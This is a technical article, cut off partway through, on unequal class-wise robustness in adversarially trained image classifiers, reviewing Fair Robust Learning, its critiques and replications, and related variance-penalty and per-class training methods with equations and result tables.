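# Class-wise regularization in fair adversarial training, and where it falls short

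## Adversarial training and the unequal robustness of classes

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, ship or truck. Changes to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier return the wrong class. Adversarial training reduces these errors by training the network on pictures altered in this way. The protection is partial and very uneven across classes. The same network may correctly classify two thirds of car pictures under attack but fewer than one in five cat pictures.

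Robust fairness is the degree to which a model's robustness is equal across classes. Average robustness hides differences between classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision system is robust on average but weak on the class "human", which an attacker could then target. Since 2020, researchers have tried to even out robustness with methods that act on whole classes. They give weak classes heavier loss weights, change the strength of the attacks used to train on them, or penalize differences between classes. These methods are collectively called class-wise regularization.

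### How adversarial training works

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, bounded perturbation chosen to make a classifier err. The bound is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs divided equally among ten classes, and a budget of 8/255, which means that each colour value of a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. It misclassified about 6% of unaltered test images and 100% of them under attack.

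Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in 2017, as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

Here θ denotes the weights of the network h, xᵢ a training image, yᵢ its true class and xᵢ′ the altered image. The loss ℓ is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. The inner part finds, for each image, the permitted alteration that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on these altered images. Training alternates between the two because the most damaging alteration changes whenever the weights do.

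For a deep network the inner problem has no exact solution that anyone can compute at reasonable cost, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack builds a perturbation δ in small steps:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(h_\theta(x+\delta^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

At each step, the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows the direction to change each colour value to make the network's answer worse. It moves each value by a fixed amount α in that direction. The operator Π then clips any value whose total change exceeds the budget. PGD-20 repeats this twenty times.

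A popular variant, TRADES, keeps clean and altered images apart in the loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(h_\theta(x_i),\,h_\theta(x_i')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the network's output on the clean image and its output on the worst altered version, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two probability distributions. Raising β, the strength of this penalty, trades accuracy on clean images for robustness. When Xu and colleagues raised it from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10, the network's error rate on test images under attack fell from 57.7% to 49.3%, while its error rate without any attack rose from 14.6% to 19.6%.

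### Clean, boundary and robust error

A classifier f can fail on an image from class k in two ways. It may misclassify the image as it stands, or it may classify it correctly and then give way under attack. The probabilities of these failures are the clean error and the boundary error of the class:

$$R_{\text{clean}}(k)=\Pr\big[f(x)\ne y \mid y=k\big]$$

$$R_{\text{bndy}}(k)=\Pr\big[f(x)=y \text{ and } f(x+\delta)\ne y \text{ for some } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon \mid y=k\big]$$

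The robust error of the class is the probability that some permitted perturbation, including none at all, produces a wrong answer. It is therefore the sum of the two:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(k)=R_{\text{clean}}(k)+R_{\text{bndy}}(k)$$

The overall errors are defined without the condition on class k, and on a dataset with classes of equal size, each is the average of the class errors. In Xu and colleagues' PGD-trained network, an average clean error of 15.5% and an average boundary error of 40.9% add up to a robust error of 56.4%.

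The division matters because a class can be weak for either reason, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. The table gives per-class figures for the same network, a PreAct-ResNet18 (a medium-sized convolutional network), under PGD-20 at a budget of 8/255. Each boundary error is the robust error minus the clean error, both as listed in the paper.

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training (%) | Clean error, PGD training (%) | Boundary error, PGD training (%) | Robust error, PGD training (%) |
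|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Deer | 6.1 | 20.8 | 53.9 | 74.7 |
| Bird | 6.4 | 23.3 | 45.1 | 68.4 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 39.5 | 66.4 |
| Frog | 5.1 | 12.6 | 38.9 | 51.5 |
| Horse | 5.2 | 9.8 | 37.2 | 47.0 |
| Airplane | 4.0 | 11.7 | 33.2 | 44.9 |
| Truck | 4.3 | 9.5 | 32.8 | 42.3 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 34.4 | 40.8 |
| Automobile | 1.8 | 6.1 | 28.2 | 34.3 |

Dogs have a higher clean error than deer but a much lower boundary error, so they end up safer under attack. (The paper is not quite consistent with itself: its class values average 55.3%, not 56.4%, and its text puts the cat's robust error at 82.4%. Discrepancies of a point or so do not touch the pattern.)

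### The discovery of the disparity

Unequal accuracy has long been a problem when some classes have few training images. In 2020 and 2021, researchers were surprised to find it on datasets with equally sized classes, and to find that adversarial training made it much worse. In the table, the cat's robust error is 48.4 points above the automobile's. Xu and colleagues saw similar disparities with a larger network, with TRADES, with a different way of measuring the perturbation, and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where robust error was 73.7% for the digit 8 and 38.8% for the digit 1.

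In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) examined six datasets. The gap between the most and least robust classes was 40 to 50 percentage points on four of them and 80 points on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. It was 6 points on the handwritten digits of MNIST, even though overall robustness there exceeded 95%. They also tested four training methods against five attacks on CIFAR-10, and in all twenty combinations the automobile class was the most robust and the cat class the least.

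Xu and colleagues wrote that the disparity between classes does not exist in ordinarily trained networks, whereas Benz and colleagues found a milder form of it there. The figures in the table fit the second view better. Ordinary training leaves a gap of 9.5 percentage points in clean error between cat and automobile, and adversarial training widens it to 28.7. Robust error is equal across classes after ordinary training only because it is 100% for every class.

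### Why some classes fare worse

Architecture and training details seem to have little effect on how accuracy varies between classes. Benz and colleagues measured how far each class's accuracy was from the average, then compared the resulting patterns between networks using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same pattern. The similarity was always above 0.93 across ordinarily trained architectures on CIFAR-10, and above 0.92 across adversarially trained ones on ImageNet. It stayed above 0.97 when the optimiser, learning-rate schedule or weight decay changed. Similarity was lower on MNIST, at 0.64 between two small networks, but for photographs the evidence suggests that the pattern comes from the data.

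The weak classes each closely resemble another class. Under attack, networks mistake cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats. All six animals in the table have a higher robust error than any of the four vehicles, and networks seldom confuse an animal with a vehicle. To test whether similar classes cause the errors, Tian and colleagues took 200 cat pictures that a network had classified as dogs under attack, removed the dog class from the training data and trained the network again. The retrained network classified 119 of the 200 correctly under attack. Some of that gain would be expected anyway, because a nine-class problem is easier than a ten-class one, but the presence of the dog class plainly caused many of the errors.

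The low robustness of the cat class comes partly from the backgrounds of the pictures, not only from the resemblance between the animals. The same group noticed that the most robust cat pictures had white backgrounds, so they painted the background white in all 1,000 cat pictures in the test set. Robust accuracy on cats rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%.

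None of this explains why adversarial training should widen a gap that already exists. Xu and colleagues offer a model simple enough to solve. It has two equally common classes, labelled −1 and +1, whose data points form Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. Every coordinate has mean −η in class −1 and +η in class +1. The standard deviation is σ in class −1 and Kσ in class +1, with K greater than 1, so class +1 is more spread out and harder to classify. The best linear classifier adds up the coordinates, adds a constant b, and answers +1 if the total is positive. A larger b therefore gives the hard class more room. For ordinary training the best constant is

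$$b=g(\eta)=\frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,d\eta-K\sqrt{\frac{4d^2\eta^2}{(K^2-1)^2}+d\sigma^2 q(K)},\qquad q(K)=\frac{2\ln K}{K^2-1}$$

An attacker with budget ε pushes every coordinate towards the other class by ε. Minimising robust error is therefore the same as solving the ordinary problem with centres at ±(η − ε), and the best constant becomes g(η − ε). Because g is increasing, the constant shrinks and the boundary moves towards the hard class.

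The paper's two-dimensional example uses η = 2, ε = 0.5 and variances of 1 and 2. Under the formula, robust training lowers the clean error of the easy class from 0.76% to 0.50% and raises that of the hard class from 1.12% to 1.48%, while the average rises only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Robust error also falls for the easy class, from 4.2% to 3.1%, and rises for the hard class, from 3.7% to 4.7%. Minimising average robust error can therefore make one class less robust than it would be under ordinary training.

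The model does not match practice, where adversarial training raises the clean error of every class. Xu and colleagues fix this by adding many weak features, each smaller than the perturbation budget, which an ordinary classifier uses and a robust one must ignore. Both classes then lose clean accuracy, and the hard class loses more. The argument still depends on the classes having unequal spread. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, proved for linear classifiers that if two Gaussian classes are equally common and equally spread, robustness reduces the clean accuracy of both by the same amount. On this account, adversarial training amplifies an existing difference in difficulty rather than creating one. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, report that the disparity in robust accuracy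 grows with the perturbation budget used in training.

The same classes were weakest in a recent audit. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) scored 17 publicly available robust CIFAR-10 models without running any attacks. For each image, it used the margin between the network's confidence in the true class and in the runner-up to derive a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the prediction, then averaged these bounds by class. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of the models and dog in the other four. Models with higher average scores tended to have wider gaps between classes. The results show that the pattern holds across many training methods, but they are weaker evidence of how the newest models behave, since most of the audited models date from 2019 to 2021.

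### Measuring fairness

Three measures recur in this literature. Here, aₖ is the robust accuracy of class k (one minus its robust error), C is the number of classes, and ā is the average of the aₖ.

- Worst-class robust error is the robust error of the class that fares worst, or 1 − min aₖ.
- Maximum class discrepancy is the robust accuracy of the best class minus that of the worst, or max aₖ − min aₖ.
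- The variance of class errors is (1/C) Σ (aₖ − ā)². It is the same whether one computes it from errors or accuracies, and it takes in the middle classes that the other two measures ignore.

For the PGD-trained network in the table above they come to 82.7%, 48.4 points and about 243 squared points.

An example with three classes shows a weakness in the second and third measures. Model B below is the same as Model A, except that it performs worse on Model A's best class.

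| Model | Robust accuracy by class (%) | Average (%) | Worst-class robust error (%) | Maximum class discrepancy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 50, 30 | 50.0 | 70 | 40 | 267 |
| B | 50, 50, 30 | 43.3 | 70 | 20 | 89 |
| C | 66, 50, 40 | 52.0 | 60 | 26 | 115 |

Model B is the fairest of the three by discrepancy and variance, although no class does better in B than in A. Model C is at least as good as B on every class, yet it scores worse on both measures and ranks first only by worst-class robust error.

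In *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the loss weight of each class during adversarial training, raising it for classes below the average and lowering it for the rest. In a wide residual network, the gap in robust accuracy between the best and worst classes fell from 50.7 to 25.6 points. The worst class gained 3.4 points, but the best lost 21.7, and the average dropped from 43.8% to 34.3%. In a smaller network, the worst class gained 10.7 points, but the average still fell from 47.8% to 39.2%. A claim of improved fairness therefore needs to include the worst-class and average robust accuracy as well as the gap.

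### Attacks that flatter a model, and the choice of checkpoint

All these measures depend on the attack used. If PGD finds a perturbation that works, the picture is vulnerable, but a better attack might succeed where PGD fails, so the robust error it measures is a lower bound on the true one. PGD is less reliable when the gradient is a poor guide to such perturbations. Tian and colleagues studied a defence called hypersphere embedding, whose networks spread their confidence almost evenly over the classes and so give PGD little direction. The model's robust accuracy under PGD was 60.7%, but it fell to 50.4% when they sharpened the confidences before computing the gradient for the same attack.

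Under the sharpened attack, robust accuracy fell unevenly across classes, by 7.5 points on automobiles, 16.9 on cats and 24.9 on deer, and the maximum class discrepancy grew from 44.8 to 54.1 points. A weak attack can therefore make a model look fairer as well as more robust. It can also distort comparisons between methods, since a plain PGD-trained network lost only 0.3 points on average to the sharpened attack.

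AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is the usual safeguard against overestimating robustness. It combines four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and one that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Using different attacks helps when one of them stalls, and fixing the settings leaves researchers little room to test their own defence too leniently. The result is still a lower bound on robust error, though usually a tighter one than PGD gives.

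Another complication is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test data falls late in training while robust accuracy on training data keeps rising. Some papers therefore report the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from partway through training) and others report the last. Their robust accuracy can differ by several points, enough to obscure the difference between two fairness methods.

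### Acting on classes or on examples

A class-wise method uses one setting per class. In the simplest case, it multiplies the loss of each training example by a weight that depends only on its label, so the objective is a sum of terms w(yᵢ)·ℓᵢ and every cat picture has the same weight. Other class-wise methods give each class its own perturbation budget, or add a constraint or penalty on the class errors. Example-level weighting replaces w(yᵢ) with a separate weight wᵢ for each picture, and this weight may be zero. A blurred cat on a cluttered sofa can then count for more than a clear cat on a white background, even though both have the same label.

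The two approaches can have overlapping effects. If most of the hard pictures are cats and deer, a rule that favours hard pictures will also favour those classes, even though it doesn't use class labels. Chenhao Lin and colleagues argue that the finer control over individual pictures is better. The earliest remedies nevertheless adjusted training by class. One of them, Xu and colleagues' Fair Robust Learning, raises the loss weight or the perturbation budget of any class whose error is too far above the average.

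## Fair Robust Learning: loss weights and perturbation budgets set by constraints

Fair Robust Learning (FRL), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2021, retrains a network that has already been adversarially trained. Its Reweight variant raises the loss weights of weak classes, and its Remargin variant raises their perturbation budgets. The two can be used together.

### The constrained problem

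The method aims for clean error and robust error that are roughly equal across classes. The obvious way to write this is to minimise average robust error while limiting how far any class may exceed the average on either measure. But robust error already contains clean error, so any extra weight on the robust error of cats also adds weight to their clean error, and nobody can adjust the two separately. Xu and colleagues therefore put boundary error in the place of robust error:

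$$\min_f\ \bar R_{\text{clean}}+\bar R_{\text{bndy}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{cases}R_{\text{clean}}(k)-\bar R_{\text{clean}}\le\tau_1\\ R_{\text{bndy}}(k)-\bar R_{\text{bndy}}\le\tau_2\end{cases}\ \text{for every class } k$$

The bars mark averages over the whole dataset. The thresholds τ₁ and τ₂ are both 5 percentage points in one set of experiments and 7 in another. If a network met both constraints at 5 points, no class could have a robust error more than 10 points above the average. In the PGD-trained network, the cat class's robust error is 26 points above the average.

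The constraints limit how far each class's error is from the average, not the error itself. If the worst boundary error is 55.9% and the average is 40.9%, the constraints can be met by reducing the worst class's error to 45.9%, or by letting the average rise to 50.9% while the worst class stays the same. The objective discourages the second outcome because it counts every error, but no constraint prevents it.

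### How multipliers become class weights

Neural networks cannot be trained under hard constraints directly, so FRL turns each constraint into a penalty:

$$L(f,\phi)=\bar R_{\text{clean}}+\bar R_{\text{bndy}}+\sum_k\phi^k_{\text{clean}}\big(R_{\text{clean}}(k)-\bar R_{\text{clean}}-\tau_1\big)^+ +\sum_k\phi^k_{\text{bndy}}\big(R_{\text{bndy}}(k)-\bar R_{\text{bndy}}-\tau_2\big)^+$$

The superscript + replaces negative values with zero, so a class within its limit adds nothing. Each φ is a Lagrange multiplier that weights the amount by which a class exceeds its limit. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and two kinds of error, so there are twenty multipliers. Training adjusts the network to decrease L and the multipliers to increase it, so a multiplier keeps growing for as long as its class exceeds the limit. Agarwal and colleagues had used the same method in 2018 to impose fairness on ordinary classifiers.

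Collecting the terms that belong to one class shows what a price does to the loss. With C classes of equal size, the boundary error of class k counts with a relative weight of

$$w_k=1+C\,\phi^k_{\text{bndy}}-\sum_{j}\phi^j_{\text{bndy}}$$

where a class within its limit has its φ set to zero. Suppose that one class of ten violates its constraint and has a price of 0.2. Its weight is then 1 + 2 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the weight of each of the other nine drops to 0.8. The subtraction comes from the average inside the constraint. Higher errors in the other classes raise the average and so shrink the measured violation.

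Errors are counts of mistakes and have no useful gradient, so FRL trains on substitutes. It uses the ordinary loss on the clean image in place of clean error, and the Kullback-Leibler term from TRADES in place of boundary error. It multiplies each image's two loss terms by the corresponding weights for its class.

### One round of training

Before training starts, 300 training images from each class are set aside as validation data, and all multipliers begin at zero. Each round then runs as follows:

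1. Measure the clean and boundary error of every class on the validation images.
2. Move each multiplier by φ ← φ + α(R(k) − R̄ − τ), where α is a step size.
3. Train the network with the new weights, and return to the first step.

The algorithm stops when the network meets all the constraints. In the experiments, α started at 0.05 and fell by a factor of ten every 40 epochs (passes through the training data).

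The PGD-trained network has a worst-class boundary error of 55.9% and an average of 40.9%, so with the 5-point threshold the violation is 0.559 − 0.409 − 0.05 = 0.10. Multiplied by the step size, this raises the multiplier from 0 to 0.005. By the formula above, the weight of the worst class rises to 1.045 and the others fall to 0.995, which hardly matters on its own. If the loop runs once per epoch and the violation stays at ten points, the multiplier reaches 0.2 after 40 epochs, the case worked out above. The next 40 epochs add only 0.02, so the schedule nearly freezes the weights after the first stage.

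Going by the per-class figures, the worst boundary error in this example must belong to deer, not cats (53.9% in the per-class list, 55.9% in the summary table). Cats have the worst robust error mainly because the network misclassifies so many of them before any attack. FRL would therefore put its clean-error weight mainly on cats and its boundary-error weight mainly on deer. A method based on robust error alone could not make this distinction.

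The loop enforces the constraints only approximately. With 300 images, the sampling error on a class error near 56% is about 2.9 points, more than half the threshold the loop has to detect. The multipliers should also be non-negative, but the printed update has no floor at zero, so an implementation has to add one.

### Larger budgets in place of weights

Remargin leaves the weight on boundary error alone and changes the attack. The class's own budget grows by the rule

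$$\epsilon_k\leftarrow\epsilon_k\cdot\exp\big(\alpha\,(R_{\text{bndy}}(k)-\tau_2)\big)$$

The reasoning is that a network trained to withstand changes of, say, 12/255 will usually withstand changes of 8/255 more often than one trained at 8/255. The weights on clean error appear to still apply, since the rule replaces only the boundary multipliers. No budget may exceed 16/255, because large budgets reduce accuracy on clean images.

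The printed rule omits the average, which changes what the method does. It raises the budget of every class whose boundary error is above 5%, and even the automobile class has an error of 28.2%. If the step size is again 0.05, the budget of a class with a boundary error of 55.9% grows by 2.6% per round, from 8/255 to 8.2/255 in the first, and reaches the cap after 28 rounds at that rate. The automobile budget grows by 1.2% per round. If the rule should include the average, as the constraint does, the weak class's budget grows by only 0.5% per round and is about 9.8/255 after 40 rounds. As printed, the rule makes Remargin largely a way of strengthening training for all classes, with larger increases for weak ones.

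### Results

The two tables show error rates in per cent for a PreAct-ResNet18 under PGD at 8/255, with thresholds of 5 points. "Baseline reweighting" applies Agarwal and colleagues' approach directly, adding weight to whichever class has the highest robust error on the training data.

**CIFAR-10**

| Method | Clean, average | Boundary, average | Robust, average | Clean, worst class | Boundary, worst class | Robust, worst class |
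|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 15.5 | 40.9 | 56.4 | 33.8 | 55.9 | 82.7 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 19.6 | 29.9 | 49.3 | 39.1 | 49.5 | 77.6 |
| Baseline reweighting | 19.2 | 39.2 | 58.2 | 28.3 | 53.7 | 80.1 |
| FRL, Reweight | 16.0 | 41.6 | 57.6 | 22.5 | 54.2 | 73.3 |
| FRL, Remargin | 16.9 | 35.0 | 51.9 | 24.9 | 50.6 | 75.5 |
| FRL, both | 17.0 | 35.7 | 52.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 69.5 |

**SVHN**

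| Method | Clean, average | Boundary, average | Robust, average | Clean, worst class | Boundary, worst class | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 9.4 | 37.0 | 46.4 | 19.8 | 53.9 | 73.7 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 10.5 | 32.5 | 43.1 | 23.4 | 52.5 | 76.6 |
| Baseline reweighting | 8.8 | 39.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 54.7 | 72.1 |
| FRL, Reweight | 7.9 | 38.2 | 46.1 | 13.3 | 56.4 | 69.7 |
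| FRL, Remargin | 9.2 | 39.7 | 48.9 | 17.4 | 49.6 | 67.0 |
| FRL, both | 7.7 | 36.2 | 43.9 | 12.8 | 51.2 | 64.0 |

On CIFAR-10, Reweight lowered the worst clean error by 11.3 points but the worst boundary error by only 1.7. On SVHN, it raised the worst boundary error by 2.5 points. Its gains for the weakest class under attack therefore seem to come almost entirely from images the network previously misclassified without any attack. Remargin lowered the worst boundary error by 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on SVHN. Even so, it left the weakest CIFAR-10 class with a higher robust error than Reweight did, because robust error depends on both clean and boundary error, and the class with the highest boundary error may not have the highest robust error.

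The combination did best for the weakest class. Compared with PGD training, it cut worst-class robust error by 13.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.7 on SVHN, and it also lowered average robust error. It raised average clean error by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN all three variants lowered average clean error.

The two variants differ more on a larger network, WRN28 (a wide residual network with 28 layers). On CIFAR-10, Reweight lowered worst-class robust error from 78.8% to 76.8%, Remargin to 70.5%, and the combination to 67.1%. On SVHN, the error was 71.2% with PGD training, 70.7% with Reweight, 65.5% with Remargin, and 63.1% with the combination.

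The thresholds had little control over the outcome. Loosening them from 5 to 7 points should let the gaps widen, yet on SVHN with the smaller network it reduced worst-class robust error from 69.7% to 67.8% for Reweight and from 67.0% to 64.8% for Remargin. The tables give one figure per method with no spread across runs, so differences of a point or two may be noise. FRL narrows the gaps, but none of the 24 FRL networks in the paper meets its boundary constraint on the test data. The closest is the combination on SVHN with the larger network, whose worst class is 10.3 points above the average when the threshold allows 7.

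An independent replication supports Reweight more than Remargin. In *[Re] An Implementation of Fair Robust Learning*, Ian Hardy (2022) rebuilt the method with a much smaller network and dataset, so that it could run in about ten hours on a free cloud processor. Reweight narrowed the differences between classes in both clean error and robustness. Remargin also narrowed them, with some loss of performance, but did not make the weakest classes more robust. Hardy could not tune the settings thoroughly, so this is modest evidence against Remargin, but it suggests that the benefit of larger budgets depends on the network or the tuning.

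### The deer experiment

To find out why Reweight does so little for boundary error, Xu and colleagues trained two series of CIFAR-10 networks, changing only how they treated the deer class. In the first series, they multiplied the weight on deer's boundary error by factors from 1 to 4.5. Deer's boundary error fell, but its clean error rose. In the second, they kept the weights equal and multiplied deer's perturbation budget in training by factors from 1 to 2.5. Boundary error and robust error both fell, and clean error did not rise.

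The first result is possible because a picture that becomes wrong even without an attack no longer counts towards boundary error. Suppose that 5 deer in every 100 make this move. Using the per-class figures, boundary error falls from 53.9% to 48.9%, clean error rises from 20.8% to 25.8%, and robust error stays at 74.7%. The network has satisfied the weighted term without protecting one more deer. The Kullback-Leibler substitute leaves the same loophole open, because it rewards the same answer on the clean and the altered picture, right or wrong. (The paper's account is a little uneven here. In proposing Remargin it describes extra weight as insufficient to reduce boundary error, while the experiment shows a reduction paid for in clean error.)

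A larger budget has no such loophole, at least for the class that receives it. The model of two Gaussian classes from the same paper gives a reason, if one extends it to separate budgets. Let the hard class train with budget ε₊ and the easy class with ε₋. The attacks then move the two centres by different amounts, and the best constant becomes

$$b=g\!\left(\eta-\frac{\epsilon_++\epsilon_-}{2}\right)+\frac{d\,(\epsilon_+-\epsilon_-)}{2}$$

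The second term pushes the boundary away from the class with the larger budget. In the two-dimensional example (η = 2, variances 1 and 2), raising the hard class's training budget from 0.5 to 1 lowers its clean error from 1.48% to 0.89%, and its robust error at a budget of 0.5 from 4.7% to 3.1%. Both parts of its error fall because the model now assigns more of the input space to that class.

The easy class loses robustness as the hard class gains it. The easy class's robust error rises from 3.1% to 5.5%, and the average rises from 3.9% to 4.3%. This transfer need not be as complete in a deep network, which can reshape its boundary in ways that a straight line cannot. The deer experiment cannot settle how large the transfer is, because it tracked only one class on one dataset, and a budget that helps deer may well make horses or birds less robust.

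### Does FRL level down?

In *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) objected that FRL makes classes more equal by worsening performance on the better ones, and they repeated this objection in the version published in 2023. In the 2022 version, they also wrote that FRL's class reweighting is "not actually useful to robust fairness" and proposed a method based on how attacks move images from class to class.

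FRL's tables list only the average and worst-class errors, but CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, so the average for the other nine can be calculated from these. If a different class becomes the worst after retraining, this calculation can only understate the harm to the nine classes that were better off before. The next table applies it to the networks trained with 5-point thresholds. Values are in points of robust error, and negative numbers are improvements.

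| Network and variant | Worst class, against PGD training | Other nine, against PGD training | Worst class, against TRADES (β = 6) | Other nine, against TRADES (β = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, Reweight | −9.4 | +2.4 | −4.3 | +9.7 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Remargin | −7.2 | −4.2 | −2.1 | +3.1 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, both | −13.2 | −2.6 | −8.1 | +4.7 |
| WRN28, Reweight | −2.0 | +2.7 | +5.0 | +7.3 |
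| WRN28, Remargin | −8.3 | +2.4 | −1.3 | +7.0 |
| WRN28, both | −11.7 | +2.4 | −4.7 | +7.1 |

Measured against PGD training, the objection holds for every variant on the larger network. On the smaller network, it holds for Reweight except with the looser threshold, where average robust error fell from 56.4% to 54.0% and the worst class improved by 7.5 points. It fails for Remargin and the combination on the smaller network, because the other classes improved as well.

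PGD training is a lenient baseline for judging what FRL gives up, though, because FRL takes its boundary term from TRADES and Remargin adds stronger attacks. Ordinary TRADES with β = 6 achieves much of the improvement in average robustness without considering classes. On the WRN28, TRADES and the combined FRL are easy to compare because their average clean error is nearly the same, at 15.5% and 15.4%. The combined FRL improves the worst class by 4.7 points over TRADES but makes the other nine worse by 7.1 on average. Reweight alone does worse than TRADES on both measures. The case for FRL is better on the smaller network, where the worst class gains 8.1 points over TRADES and clean error is lower by 2.6 points on average and 12.3 for the worst class.

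Sun and colleagues also retrained FRL, using its published code, a ResNet-18 and the same kind of attack. On CIFAR-10, the combination with 5-point thresholds lowered worst-class robust error from 81.2%, the figure for their PGD-trained network, to 80.6%. With 7-point thresholds it reached 76.2%. TRADES with β = 6 had a worst-class robust error of 73.8% and a lower average robust error than either FRL network, but its worst-class clean error was 36.3%, against 26.9% and 27.5% for FRL. The original paper reported a gain of 13.2 points for what should be the same method, far more than the 0.6 points in the rerun. The cause could lie in the training details, since the networks are slightly different versions and neither paper makes clear which checkpoint it tested, but the discrepancy shows at least that the original gains are fragile.

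The rerun does not support the objection as stated. The paper raising it reports that the 7-point version increased average robust error by 1.64 points, but its own table shows a decrease of that amount, from 52.90% to 51.26%. Only average clean error rose, by 1.67 points. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the 5-point version lowered worst-class robust error from 84.2% under PGD training to 81.3%, and average robust error from 67.2% to 60.1%, which is the opposite of levelling down. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, worst-class robust error was still 97%, one point below PGD training, so there was almost no gain that could have come at other classes' expense.

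They also did not run Reweight on its own, so their conclusion about class reweighting rests on networks that combined it with larger perturbation budgets. FRL's own WRN28 results are better evidence for that conclusion, because extra weight raised the weakest CIFAR-10 class by 2 points and lowered the other classes by more than that on average.

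## A variance penalty and training settings tuned for each class

FRL retrains a finished network, whereas two later methods adjust every class from the start of training. Fairly Adversarial Training, from 2022, penalizes the variance of the class losses. Class-wise calibrated Fair Adversarial training (CFA), from 2023, gives each class its own perturbation budget and its own β. CFA tends to give hard classes smaller budgets, while FRL's Remargin gives them larger ones.

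### Larger budgets and a wider spread

Ma, Wang and Liu, in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. They then attacked them at 16/255 and 20/255, at least twice the usual test budget. In all three networks, average robust accuracy and its variance between classes both rose with the training budget. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for a ResNet50 under FGSM, a one-step version of PGD, at 16/255.

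| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 39.9 | 34.2 | 28.9 |
| 8/255 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 49.6 | 53.5 | 37.7 |
| 12/255 | 8.9 | 13.7 | 50.4 | 60.4 | 39.4 |
| 16/255 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 51.4 | 62.4 | 41.3 |

Robust accuracy falls for cats and deer and nearly doubles for ships. These per-class figures are better evidence than the variances, because classes cannot differ much when nearly all of them have robust accuracy close to zero. Under PGD-20, a ResNet18 trained at 4/255 has an average robust accuracy of only 3.5%, with a standard deviation across classes of 3.2 points. The same network trained at 16/255 averages 22.5%, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points. As a share of the average, the standard deviation falls from 0.89 at 4/255 to 0.50 at 16/255.

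The theory uses two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier, like the model from Xu and colleagues, but lets one class be more common. Let m be the distance between the class centres in each of d coordinates, σ the standard deviation of both classes, and r the ratio of the common class's frequency to the rare one's. The robust errors are then

$$R_{\text{common}}=\Phi\Big(-\frac{\sqrt d\,(m-2\epsilon_{\text{test}})}{2\sigma}-\frac{\sigma\ln r}{\sqrt d\,(m-2\epsilon_{\text{train}})}\Big)$$

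$$R_{\text{rare}}=\Phi\Big(-\frac{\sqrt d\,(m-2\epsilon_{\text{test}})}{2\sigma}+\frac{\sigma\ln r}{\sqrt d\,(m-2\epsilon_{\text{train}})}\Big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. (The paper has an unspecified positive constant K in place of the logarithm. Solving for the best classifier gives K = d ln r.) The first term is the same for both classes. The second lowers the error of the common class and raises that of the rare one, and it grows with the training budget.

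In an example with d = 2, m = 4, σ = 1 and a test budget of 0.5, one class is three times as common as the other. After ordinary training, the robust errors are 1.0% for the common class and 2.7% for the rare one. Training with a budget of 0.5 lowers the common class's error to 0.9% but raises the rare class's to 3.1%.

If the classes are equally common, ln r is zero and the gap disappears at every budget, which agrees with the proof by Hu and colleagues. CIFAR-10's classes are equally common, so the equal-spread case cannot explain Ma and colleagues' results, though they use it to do so. Their more general theorem can explain them, because it allows the weaker class to also have the larger spread. The theorem covers only training budgets no larger than the test budget, and it assumes that both classes train with the same budget.

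### The variance penalty

Fairly Adversarial Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\tilde\ell_j+\lambda\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big(R_i-\bar R\big)^2$$

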